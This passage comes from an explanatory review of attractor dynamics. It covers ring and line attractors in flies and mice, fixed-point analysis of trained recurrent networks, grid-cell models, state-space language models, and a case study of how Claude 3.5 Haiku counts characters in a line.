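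Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, review evidence that the firing pattern of grid cells can deteriorate badly without visual input, which seems to point the other way. The two findings are compatible if the torus survives but the position it represents drifts away from the animal's true location. Each cell would still fire at its usual place on the torus, but at shifting places on the floor, so a map of its firing would blur. Recording a whole module in darkness could distinguish this drift from a loss of the torus.

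### Moving the fly's heading with light

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) applied the perturbation test to the fly's compass. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light by giving them a light-sensitive protein. While a tethered fly beat its wings in place, they filmed the compass neurons with one laser setting and activated a small part of the ring with a stronger one.

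Kim and colleagues could observe storage with little updating because they used tethered flying flies. In walking flies, the bump follows turns in darkness. In the tethered flying flies, it persisted in the dark but seldom followed turns, perhaps because the tether deprived the flies of normal signals from their balance organs.

When they used light to activate a new part of the ring, a second bump formed there and the original one faded. After they switched off the light, the new bump shrank to the height of a natural one but stayed active, either holding its position for several seconds or drifting slowly. In the ring model, the light had pushed the state both off the ring and along it. The extra height disappeared because it was an off-manifold change, while the change in position lasted.

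The bump drifted slowly through neighbouring neurons, as it would if they excited one another. If each neuron kept itself active through some internal process, the bump should have stayed with the neurons that the light had activated. If lingering visual input controlled it, it should have returned to its old position. If the neurons simply competed, with one group winning at random, it should sometimes have jumped to a distant part of the ring. Altering the compass neurons' activity also altered the stored heading, so these neurons do more than display a value stored elsewhere. Other cell types may still belong to the loop that maintains the heading.

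Kim and colleagues then used light to estimate how far the excitation reaches. They compared a model with broad, cosine-shaped connections, like the one described earlier, with a model in which only close neighbours excite each other and inhibition is uniform. In the cosine model, making the bump jump halfway around the ring takes a stronger input than making it jump a quarter of the way, whereas in the local model both jumps take the same input. The laser power needed for the two jumps did not differ significantly, and the estimated input strength matched the local model better.

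*Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) connects the stored heading to the fly's behaviour. It reports experiments that briefly stimulated one type of the turning neurons that move the bump. The bump jumped to a new position, and the fly, apparently believing that it had been knocked off course, usually turned to compensate. In 40% of trials this turn brought the bump back to where it had started. Because the correction passed through the fly's legs and back into its brain, a perturbation experiment also has to record behaviour. With only the neural recording, the bump's return might be mistaken for evidence of a stable fixed point.

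### Fitting a line to the mouse hypothalamus

The best evidence from mammals comes from neurons in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus that help to control aggression in male mice. Earlier recordings during fights had suggested that the activity of these neurons moves along a line as aggression rises, and that it stays raised afterwards. This might reflect a persistent internal state, but a slowly changing smell or a signal from another brain area could produce the same activity.

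Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by activating individual neurons with light. This required holding the mouse's head still under a microscope, so the mouse could watch a fight but not take part in one. They first showed in freely moving mice that about 70% of the neurons contributing to the line were the same whether a mouse was fighting or watching a fight. They then placed head-fixed mice in front of a male that attacked intruders.

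To choose which neurons to stimulate, they fitted a recurrent switching linear dynamical system to each mouse's recording. This model approximates complicated motion by switching between simple linear rules. It has two main equations:

x(t) = A_z x(t−1) + b_z + noise

y(t) = C x(t) + d + noise

Here y is the list of recorded neural activities and x is a pair of hidden numbers, x₁ and x₂, that summarise them. The matrix A_z and the constant b_z determine how x changes from one time step to the next. The label z identifies the set of rules that currently applies, and the probability of switching to another set depends on both z and x. The matrix C converts x into the activity of each neuron. The researchers chose the number of rule sets by testing the model on parts of the recording left out of the fitting, and required the model to explain at least 70% of the variance in those parts.

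The eigenvalues of A_z give time constants, by essentially the same formula as for a recurrent network. One dimension, x₁, changed slowly and the other, x₂, changed quickly. As a summary, Vinograd and colleagues used a line-attractor score:

score = log₂(longest time constant / second longest)

A score of 0 means that the two time constants are equal, and each additional point doubles their ratio. The score measures how much slower one direction is than the other, which distinguishes a line attractor from a point attractor. It does not measure how long the memory lasts, since time constants of 100 and 25 seconds give the same score, 2, as time constants of 4 seconds and 1 second.

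### Pushing along the line and away from it

The columns of C show how strongly each neuron contributes to x₁ and x₂. For each dimension, Vinograd and colleagues ranked the neurons by this contribution and selected five from the top that also responded reliably to light. The model took 15 to 20 minutes to fit, so they could do this while the same neurons were still under the microscope. They then removed the fighting mice and stimulated the five neurons together in complete darkness, in 2-second pulses with 20-second gaps.

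Activity along the line rose with each of the first three pulses to the x₁ neurons and declined slowly between them, without returning to its starting level. The network was adding up the pulses, even though no fight was in view. Pulses 8 seconds apart gave a similar result, and stronger light produced a larger response.

Pulses after the third added little. A leak would also limit the total eventually, but probably not so soon. With a time constant of 100 seconds, a gap of 20 seconds preserves 82% of the stored value. If each pulse adds 1 unit, the total at the end of each of the first four gaps should be 0.82, 1.49, 2.04 and 2.49, approaching 4.5 after many pulses. Vinograd and colleagues conclude that the line occupies a limited stretch of the state space. Saturation in the stimulated cells, or in the protein used to film them, might also contribute.

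Stimulating the x₂ neurons instead pushed activity off the line during each pulse, and activity returned to near its previous position during the gap. A network with a single resting point could also behave this way, so Vinograd and colleagues moved the state along the line with x₁ pulses before stimulating the x₂ neurons. Activity then returned to the new position, not the original baseline, which is consistent with a line of nearly stable points but not with a single resting point.

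Both kinds of push had their predicted effects in mice, with eight animals in the x₁ experiment and seven in the x₂ experiment. As a control, stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move the state along either. The main weakness is that the experiment tested only one direction away from the line, in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. Other directions matter because a system can look stable in one plane but not outside it, as the artificial ring did.

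### Slow cells or a slow network?

Much of this has a simpler explanation. Suppose that some hypothalamic neurons stay active long after any stimulus, each by itself, while others quickly fall silent. The fitted model would assign the slow cells to x₁ and the fast cells to x₂. Responses to pulses would then add up in the slow cells and fade in the fast cells, even if none of the cells were connected to each other.

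To test this, Vinograd and colleagues looked at x₁ neurons they had not stimulated, excluding every cell within 50 micrometres of a target in case stray light had reached it. These neurons also accumulated the pulses. Stimulating one x₁ neuron raised the activity of others for many seconds, and stimulating five raised it more. The effect was selective. In about 36% of the tested pairs of x₁ neurons, the influence was stronger than any found from an x₁ neuron to an x₂ neuron, and stimulating single x₂ neurons had little effect on other x₂ neurons.

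Differences between individual mice support the same conclusion. In eight mice, the influence of x₁ neurons on one another accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly activity had decayed along the line after the fights. The decay and the influence were measured in separate parts of the experiment, which makes the correlation more convincing, but eight mice are too few to estimate its strength precisely. The influence was almost unrelated to how quickly activity had risen when an intruder appeared. Outside input may therefore drive the rise, while connections within the area help to maintain the level afterwards.

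These results show that the x₁ neurons affect one another, but ordinary fast synapses may not be enough. Vinograd and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 spiking neurons, 200 of which formed an interconnected group. In the purely excitatory version, the network's time constant is

τ_network = τ_synapse / |1 − λ|

where τ_synapse is how long a synaptic signal lasts and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connection weights. This is the same feedback that cancels the leak in a single self-exciting unit. To get a network time constant of 100 seconds from synapses that last 0.1 seconds, λ must be 0.999. With signals that last 20 seconds, 0.8 is enough. If all the weights then grow by 1%, the fast network becomes unstable, because λ rises above 1. The slow network's time constant only changes from 100 to about 104 seconds.

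Simulated networks with fast synapses did not reproduce the observed timescales of about 50 to 200 seconds, but networks with signals lasting around 20 seconds did. Adding fast inhibition let these slower networks reproduce the timescales with 36% of the possible connections present, the density the researchers had estimated from the recordings. Neuropeptides could produce such long signals because they act through slow chemical reactions inside the receiving cell. Vinograd and colleagues cite a related finding that the line depends on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin.

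In this account, the cells and the network both help maintain the value. Slow chemistry inside each cell provides a memory of about 20 seconds, and feedback between cells makes it last several times longer. The area's own dynamics still hold the value, but firing rates alone would not fully describe the state, because part of the value would be stored in chemical signals that the microscope does not show.

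### A line that comes and goes

Liu, Nair and colleagues applied the same kind of model to female mice in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024). They recorded a related group of hypothalamic neurons, which control sexual receptivity, while the females mated freely. In 15 mice, activity rose along a slow dimension with an average time constant of about 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest dimension.

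Natural pauses in mating lasted only about 14 seconds, too short for a demanding test of memory. Liu and colleagues lengthened them by using light to activate neurons in the male's hypothalamus, which put him into a defensive state and stopped his advances for 1 to 5 minutes. Activity in the female's slow dimension stayed raised for minutes, but the male remained nearby, so his smell could have supplied some input. In a separate comparison, activity in the female's neurons faded sooner when the male was confined behind a perforated barrier than when the animals interacted freely. Smell alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it could still have contributed.

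With a time constant of 111 seconds, 58% of a stored value remains after one minute and 7% after five. Liu and colleagues also fitted a different model that included the male's behaviour as input and obtained a time constant of more than 200 seconds, which would leave at least 22% after five minutes. Decay this slow hardly matters for a state that has to outlast pauses of 14 seconds, but it means the result can only be called an approximate line attractor.

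In three females, Liu and colleagues also used light to briefly inhibit neurons in the area. The state left the line and then returned to the nearest point on it, at several positions along the line. A model fitted only to the undisturbed parts of the recording predicted the recovery. Silencing the whole network should have erased a memory that depended on firing alone, so either enough neurons kept firing or a slower process preserved the value while the neurons were quiet.

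The most distinctive result is that the line attractor changed with the females' hormonal cycle. Liu and colleagues followed the same neurons in four mice over several days. The average line-attractor score was 1.9 on receptive days and 0.05 on unreceptive days, when activity returned to a single resting point after each contact with the male. Removing the ovaries eliminated the line attractor, and hormone treatment restored it. Across 50 trials in females given oestrogen, the amount of activity along the line accounted for 62% of the variation in how much time a female spent accepting the male.

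The line did not simply reflect the number of physical contacts, because activity hardly rose in trials where the male mated a lot with an unreceptive female. The unreceptive days are also a check on the method, because a model that produced a line from any recording of these neurons should have produced one on those days too.

### How much depends on the fitted model

A linear model without an input term can fit slow activity only with slow internal dynamics. If the neurons are just following a slowly fading smell, the smell's timescale will look like the network's memory. Vinograd and colleagues included the intruder's presence as an input when they mapped the flow of activity in head-fixed mice. This accounts for a signal that starts and stops with the intruder, but not for one that lingers after the intruder is gone, as a smell might.

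Long time constants are also hard to estimate precisely. At ten frames per second, a time constant of 50 seconds corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.9980 per frame, and one of 200 seconds to 0.9995. An error of 0.0015 in the fitted eigenvalue can therefore change the estimated time constant fourfold. The formula in the hypothalamus studies takes the absolute value of the result, so an eigenvalue slightly above 1, which means slow growth, also gives a long time constant.

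Liu and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks to reproduce the recordings and found a similar arrangement of fixed points. This makes it less likely that the line is an artifact of switching linear models, but a hidden slow input could look like memory in either kind of model, since both were fitted to the same data.

The stimulation experiments are better evidence that the activity persists without input. Vinograd and colleagues fitted the model before stimulating any neurons, so its predictions about which pulses would accumulate and which would fade could have been wrong. The predictions held after the fighting mice had gone, when the experimenters controlled the timing of the input. The result in unstimulated neurons is especially helpful because their activity rose in step with the laser, which a fading smell would not explain. The geometry still depends on the model, which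 had only two dimensions. The analysis plotted every recovery within them, so a lasting change in another direction could have gone unnoticed.

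## Trained recurrent networks: solving for where activity stays put

The hypothalamus researchers had to estimate how activity changes from one moment to the next, and a small error in that estimate could be mistaken for a long memory. Estimation can also miss a perfect memory. Zhao and Park fitted a flexible model to 150 simulated paths of the two-variable ring network, in which every angle is a fixed point, but the fitted model had only separate fixed points around the ring, most of them stable and the rest unstable.

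An artificial network's equations and weights specify how its activity changes, so researchers can solve for its fixed points directly, without first estimating that rule.

### A search over states

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a general procedure. Let F be the network's update with the input held constant. The quantity

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

is half the squared distance that the state h moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. (They wrote the method for continuous time, where the network's velocity takes the place of F(h) − h.) The procedure has four steps:

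1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Starting from many of these states, adjust the state, and not the weights, so that q falls.
3. Keep the points where q is practically zero, which are fixed points, and those where it is below a chosen threshold, which are slow points.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point and read off its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

The search finds both stable fixed points and saddles because q is zero at both. Saddles attract the state from most directions but repel it along a few, so running the network until it settles would find only the stable points. Slow points matter because a network only has to keep a value for as long as its task lasts.

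Two units are enough to show how this works:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(0.755 h₁ − 0.255 h₂)

h₂(t+1) = tanh(0.755 h₂ − 0.255 h₁)

The tanh function keeps activity between −1 and 1 and hardly changes small numbers. One update moves the network from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.05, 0.05), giving a q of 0.0025. An update from (0.1, −0.1) moves it only to (0.1007, −0.1007), giving a q of about 0.0000004. Minimising q from many starting states gives three fixed points: (0, 0), (0.17, −0.17) and (−0.17, 0.17).

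At (0, 0) the Jacobian is the table of weights. Its eigenvector (1, 1), which changes the sum of the two activities, has the eigenvalue 0.755 − 0.255 = 0.5, so the sum halves at each step. Its eigenvector (1, −1), which changes the difference, has the eigenvalue 0.755 + 0.255 = 1.01, so the difference grows by 1% at each step. At the two outer points the eigenvalues are 0.49 and 0.98, so both points are stable.

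Suppose the network stores a difference of 0.2 and a disturbance raises both units by 0.05. After five steps, only 3% of the disturbance remains in the sum. The difference drifts more slowly, reaching 0.21 after ten steps and about 0.3 after a hundred, and it settles at 0.34. This network can therefore hold any difference between −0.34 and 0.34 in a task of ten steps, but in a task of a thousand steps it retains only which unit was ahead. Someone who looked only at its stable points would have taken it for a simple two-way switch.

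### Three bits and two numbers

Sussillo and Barak applied the search to networks they had trained without specifying a mechanism. They trained one network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and each output had to show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. Searches starting from 600 states that the network had visited found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. As the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle and eventually moved past it to the next memory. The last two points had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

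A second network, with 100 units, was trained to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be any size, so it needed to store two continuous values. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, with two almost neutral directions at each point and fast decay in all others. Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points. Trials normally lasted about 30 seconds, but the researchers had to simulate 1,000 seconds to follow the drift between slow points.

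When small random numbers were then added to the weights, the output drifted more, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place, as the theory of slow manifolds would predict.

### Counting good and bad words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran a test on ordinary language, training four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews from three collections. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 points where the average squared change per unit was below 10⁻⁸. A typical unit there changes by at most 0.0001 per word. Even if the drift never slowed, it would total less than 0.02 over a review of average length.

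The points lay along a curve aligned with the network's readout. At these points, the eigenvalue of the slowest mode gave the time constant of about 1,000 words mentioned earlier. The next two modes had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest decayed faster. When the researchers started the network in a state chosen at random from those it had visited and gave it no input, it nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

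Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the curve, negative ones such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network was mostly counting positive and negative words, and its own dynamics held the running total between words.

Counting ignores word order, but it was nearly good enough for this task. A simple classifier that uses only which words occur was right on 93.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On film reviews from IMDB, the classifier beat all four kinds of recurrent network. A line attractor may therefore be the natural solution to an easy problem, which makes it weaker evidence of how networks handle harder ones.

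A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined words that change the meaning of their neighbours. Its network learned an artificial language in which "not" reversed the next four words and "extremely" strengthened the next one. The network still had a line attractor, with an eigenvalue very close to 1. Activity along other directions, which faded much faster, indicated whether a modifier was still in effect.

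*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the attractors of a network that sorts text into N categories form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions. The simplex is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

### Choosing what to add up

A network may also have to accumulate one signal while ignoring another. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed monkeys a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the colour. The researchers recorded 1,402 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, which helps direct the gaze. When the monkey had to judge colour, motion still strongly affected neural activity but hardly affected the monkey's choice.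 Something inside the area seemed to prevent the irrelevant motion signal from accumulating.

To find a possible mechanism, they trained a recurrent network on a similar task and searched for its fixed points with the context signal on and the motion and colour signals off. In each context, the fixed points formed an approximate line attractor with a stable point at each end, one for each choice. The lines for the two contexts lay in different parts of the state space and never existed at the same time.

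The selection depended on how the state relaxed after a pulse, as well as on the lines, because relevant and irrelevant pulses initially moved the state about equally far along the line. Suppose the line runs along (1, 0) and a pulse adds (1, 1) to the state, initially moving it 1 unit along the line. If the direction that decays is (1, 1), the whole pulse fades and the state returns to where it started. If the direction that decays is (−1, 1), the pulse is the sum of (2, 0), which lasts, and (−1, 1), which fades, so the state ends up 2 units along the line.

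The lasting effect of a pulse i is the product s · i, where s is the left eigenvector of the Jacobian for the slow direction. Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. In the example, s is (1, −1) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second, so the products are 0 and 2. An experimenter who measured only the immediate movement along a line attractor could therefore badly misjudge the pulse's lasting effect.

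The line attractor depended on how the network was trained. A network trained with only strong signals and no internal noise, so that little accumulation of evidence was needed, developed a saddle between two stable choices instead of a line. Another network, trained to reproduce a growing urgency to decide, had a curve of slow points, but activity moved along it towards a single choice. Both networks selected their inputs in the same way as the original.

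Whether monkeys use this mechanism is less certain. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* that the original analysis could not have detected one alternative, in which context changes the input. Mante and colleagues had written the equations in terms of each unit's total input, and the network adds sensory signals to that total with the same weights in every context. If the equations describe firing rates instead, each unit's gain multiplies the signal, and context can change the gain.

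Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis in terms of firing rates. Most of 1,000 newly trained networks still relied mainly on a change in the selection vector. But the researchers could also construct networks that relied on changes in the input, and these reproduced the averaged recordings just as well. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani likewise found that a model with changing dynamics and one with changing inputs fitted the monkey data equally well (*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, 2024).

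Brief pulses can distinguish some of these mechanisms. If context changes the input along the line, the effect of context on the stored value appears at once. If the effect depends on relaxation, it builds up gradually. Pagan and colleagues recorded from seven rats as they judged either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds, and found fast effects in some animals and slow ones in others. These differences predicted how much the timing of a sound influenced each rat's choice (r = −0.73). Training a network produced a good hypothesis about the brain, but training more of them would not have revealed how much individual brains differ.

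### Do grid codes come from the task?

Networks trained to track heading develop slow rings, as described in the theory section. Networks trained to track position on a floor sometimes develop units that look like grid cells, and researchers have argued for years about what this shows. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the dispute.

In these experiments, a network receives a series of movements and must report the resulting position. Cueva and Wei found grid-like units in such networks in 2018, though the grids were often square rather than hexagonal. Sorscher and colleagues later obtained hexagonal grids by having the network predict the activity of artificial place cells instead of position. Each place cell's activity followed a difference of Gaussians, one bell curve minus a wider one, which gives a central peak surrounded by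 a ring of suppression. Sorscher's group argued that hexagonal grids are the best code for such targets if firing rates cannot be negative.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that the result required a narrow choice of settings and that more realistic place cells did not produce grids. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded with two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington do not think the narrow settings invalidate the result, because the brain might use those settings. They take the objection to the choice of target much more seriously, since a plain bell curve describes real place cells better.

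A short calculation shows why the target matters so much. Any pattern on the floor is a sum of waves. In a bell curve of width σ, a wave of spatial frequency k has strength e^(−σ²k²/2), so the longest waves are always the strongest. In a difference of two bell curves with widths σ₁ and σ₂, the longest waves cancel, and the strongest wave has the frequency

k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²)/(σ₂² − σ₁²)

When the widths are 12 and 17 centimetres, this wave is 64 centimetres long. An efficient code for these targets concentrates on waves of about that length, and three such waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal grid. The two widths the modeller chooses therefore set the grid's spacing before training begins.

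The task does affect how the grids are oriented. Without path integration (updating position from movement), the same targets give grids in two orientations 30° apart, a pattern nobody has seen in animals. When the network also has to path-integrate, the grids line up, as they do within a grid-cell module in animals. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for path integration, not just for position.

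Their argument is plausible, and several models without difference-of-Gaussian targets support it. But they are also assessing their own work, since Dorrell's model is one of only two that they credit with producing several modules that weren't built in. The other, by Schaeffer and colleagues, needed a combination of training penalties, including one that preserves short distances and one that keeps different places apart. People who already knew what grid cells look like chose what went into these models, so the models are better evidence that certain conditions are enough to produce grids than that evolution had to arrive at them.

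In the result that matters most for the study of held variables, two groups found that standard recurrent networks of this kind could still track position without their grid units. Units that respond in parallel bands across the floor seemed to do the tracking. Chu and colleagues explain that such a network tracks position along two directions, with a ring attractor for each, and that the grid units combine the results. The grid units' activity would trace out a torus, but it reflects a position that other units hold. In the brain, by contrast, estimated connections between grid cells and direction-sensitive grid cells match the pattern that a grid-cell attractor needs.

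### Comparing networks by their dynamics

Two networks with the same torus may thus work differently, and methods that compare only the shape of activity will miss this. In 2023 Ostrow, Eisen, Kozachkov and Fiete proposed an alternative, dynamical similarity analysis. It combines each recorded state with several earlier ones and finds the matrix A that best predicts the next combined state from the current one. Including the recent past lets a linear rule approximate nonlinear dynamics. The method then compares two networks by the distance

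d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. Two networks that use different units or axes for the same dynamics therefore have a distance near zero.

One network may hold a fixed heading while another's state moves around the same ring by 18° per step. Their activity has an identical shape, but A leaves every state in place for the first network and rotates every state by 18° for the second. No choice of C turns one A into the other, and the distance between them is 0.44. Conversely, networks with different activation functions can solve the three-bit task with differently shaped activity, and the method still measures their dynamics as similar.

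Like any linear model without an input term, the original method can make a slow input look like memory. Suppose one unit copies an input that keeps 99% of its value from step to step, while another has no such input and keeps 99% of its own activity. In both cases, the best prediction of the next value is 0.99 times the present one.

A 2025 extension, InputDSA, fits the input as well:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

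This gives A = 0 and B = 1 for the copying unit, and A = 0.99 for the unit with its own memory. Comparing A and B separately distinguishes the two units, but only if the researcher has recorded the input.

### When the input keeps changing

Fixed points also depend on the input, even when the equations are exact. In the two-unit example, adding a constant 0.001 to the first unit's input and subtracting 0.001 from the second's removes two of the three fixed points, and every state then drifts to (0.21, −0.21). A search with zero input would correctly find two stable memories for that condition, but the network has only one when it receives the added input.

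Researchers therefore have to choose a constant input typical of normal operation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used zero, which is very close to the average of all their word vectors, and got the same results with the average itself. Sussillo and Barak trained another network to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. They had to include that input when searching for fixed points, because the points did not exist without it.

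The sine network also shows how a search for fixed points can miss a memory. Its state moved continuously in loops around the fixed points, and the eigenvalues at those points correctly predicted the frequency of each wave. But if a network stored a value as the phase of such a wave, the fixed points would not reveal it.

With real text, the input changes at every word and moves the state again. For the Yelp network, a linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10%. These errors accumulated over many words, and although the fixed points explained the mechanism, the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

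It is possible to do without fixed points by following a small push along the path that the network actually takes. If J(t) is the Jacobian at step t, with the real input included, a push δ becomes

J(T) … J(2) J(1) δ

after T steps. This product shows how long a disturbance survives in one particular text. A direction that is slow at every fixed point can still lose its value if a single input erases it.

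### Language models with a recurrent state

Some modern language models make this calculation especially simple. State-space models carry a state of fixed size from one token to the next, where a transformer would keep a growing cache. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, each layer has thousands of state entries that follow the rule

h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + b(t) x(t), with a(t) = e^(−αΔ(t))

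Here x(t) is the layer's input, α is a positive number fixed by training, and the layer computes Δ(t) and b(t) from x(t) at each token. The smaller Δ(t) is, the more of the old value the layer keeps and the less of the new input it adds.

Because a(t) is always below 1, repeating one token forever drives each entry to the single value bx/(1 − a). Once the lowest layer settles, the layer above receives a constant input and settles too, and so on upwards. A search for fixed points would therefore find just one for each repeated token, not a line or ring of them, and in the limit the model retains no information about earlier tokens.

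In practice, an entry of Mamba's state may keep much of its value for a long time. Mamba's usual initialization gives time constants from less than one token to about 1,000 tokens, and training can change them. The fraction of an entry's value that remains after a given text is the product of the a(t), which equals e raised to −α times the sum of the Δ(t). With α = 1 and Δ = 0.001, an entry keeps 90% of its value over 100 tokens. If the next token has Δ = 2, only 12% of the original value is left. The eigenvalue at an ordinary token, 0.999, is accurate for that token but a poor guide to how much the entry keeps over the whole text.

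DeltaNet, another recurrent design, stores a table of associations and changes only the part that matches the current token's key. Repeating one token sets that part to a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged, so a single layer has a large continuum of fixed points. These points don't form a low-dimensional attractor, because nothing pulls the unchanged part back towards a line or a ring, and errors there persist just as stored values do.

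The equations for both designs show how long a layer can keep what it stores, but not which quantities it has learned to store. Many recent models also alternate recurrent layers with attention layers, which keep the earlier text available in a cache. A value that fades from the recurrent state may therefore still be recomputed from the cache.

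## A case study in a language model: counting characters in a line

An ordinary transformer has no recurrent state like Mamba's, but it can still contain quantities that rise and reset over a text, much as an integrator's value would. The best-studied example is the number of characters in the current line, which grows with every word and returns to zero at each line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, examining both the geometry of its activations and the attention heads that compute the count.

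### The task

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where each line will break. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. A space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the next token should be a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

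Unlike a person, a language model cannot see how much room is left on a line. It receives only a sequence of token numbers, which give neither the length of each token nor the width limit. To tell whether the next word fits, it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, subtract that count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the word.

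Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### A count on a rippled curve

A linear probe on the activations after the first two layers predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. Separate probes trained to choose among the 150 possible counts also had an error of about 5 characters.

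A linear probe can work well even when the states lie along a curve, just as the height of a point on a spiral staircase is easy to read off. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components and had a more complicated shape in the next three.

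Ten sparse features cover this curve, each active over its own range of counts. At the word "called" in the example, the features for counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65 are both active. The ranges widen as the count grows. Interpolating between the two or three active features closely reproduces the average state at each count, with slight kinks at the features themselves. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

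Gurnee and colleagues also needed the features to find the mechanism. They had first tried using probes alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They understood what to look for only after tracing which features influenced one another on a single prompt.

The model represents the count along a curve in six dimensions, a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. A straight line would need vectors of very different lengths to keep 150 positions well separated, but the normalisation steps inside a transformer remove most differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. On the curve, neighbouring counts have similar vectors and distant counts have clearly different ones.

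The ripples follow from squeezing this arrangement into a few dimensions. To avoid the complication of two ends, imagine the values on a circle, and suppose that each vector should resemble only its closest neighbours. The ideal pattern of similarity is then a sum of many waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the slowest of them. With five dimensions and very narrow neighbourhoods, the similarity between two points an angle θ apart is

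(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

This is 1 for identical points, falls to 0 at 72° and overshoots to −0.25 at about 104°. It returns to 0 at 144° and reaches 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The curve goes around once in one plane while going around twice in another, so a three-dimensional view shows ripples. Gurnee and colleagues found the same overshoot among Haiku's count vectors. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

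The rippled shape that Gurnee and colleagues call optimal is optimal only for the pattern of similarity they assumed. It is also weak evidence of a special mechanism, because a random walk in many dimensions would produce waves too. About 91% of the random walk's variance would be in the first six components, close to the 95% in Haiku. Experiments that change the activations provide better evidence.

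### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the main directions of the count curve from the activations at one early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Deleting directions can also remove other information encoded in them, so they tried a more precise intervention as well.

At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for some other count c:

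a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the original activation and μ_c is the average activation over all tokens in the data with count c. They made the change in three neighbouring early layers. They also changed the count at the preceding word, "also", to 6 less than the new value, because Haiku used the counts at both words. Replacing only the part of the activation in the six-dimensional space was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The count therefore affects the model's output, as well as being readable from its activations.

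### Comparing the count with the line width

The count is useful only when compared with the width of the line. Haiku represents the width at the line-break tokens, where another family of features responds to the number of characters since the previous break. The vectors for the widths also lie on a curve in the residual stream, but they point in mostly different directions from the vectors for the counts. The cosine similarity between a count vector and a width vector never exceeds about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction.

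Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, align the two curves. A head's query weights transform the count at the current token, and its key weights transform the width at an earlier line break. Gurnee and colleagues found that, after these transformations, each count has a similarity of almost 1 with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

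A flat circle shows how this works. Place count i at an angle of αi and width k at αk, and let the head rotate the counts forward by αε. The score that determines the head's attention is then

score = cos(α(k − i − ε))

Suppose α is 2° and ε is 5 characters. For a width of 50, the score is 0.64 at a count of 20, 0.99 at 42 and 1 at 45. For a width of 100, the same head's score peaks at 95. One fixed rotation works for every width because the score depends only on the difference k − i. The additional dimensions of the real curve make the peak narrower.

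This comparison would fail if the count and the width were each represented as a single number, because the head could only multiply them. For a count of 45, the score would be 2,250 with a width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100, so the head would attend more strongly when the line had more room left.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. For example, the first one that Gurnee and colleagues studied gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Each head's output lies almost on a single line, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve along which the character counts are evenly spaced. Changing the position on this curve changed whether Haiku broke the line.

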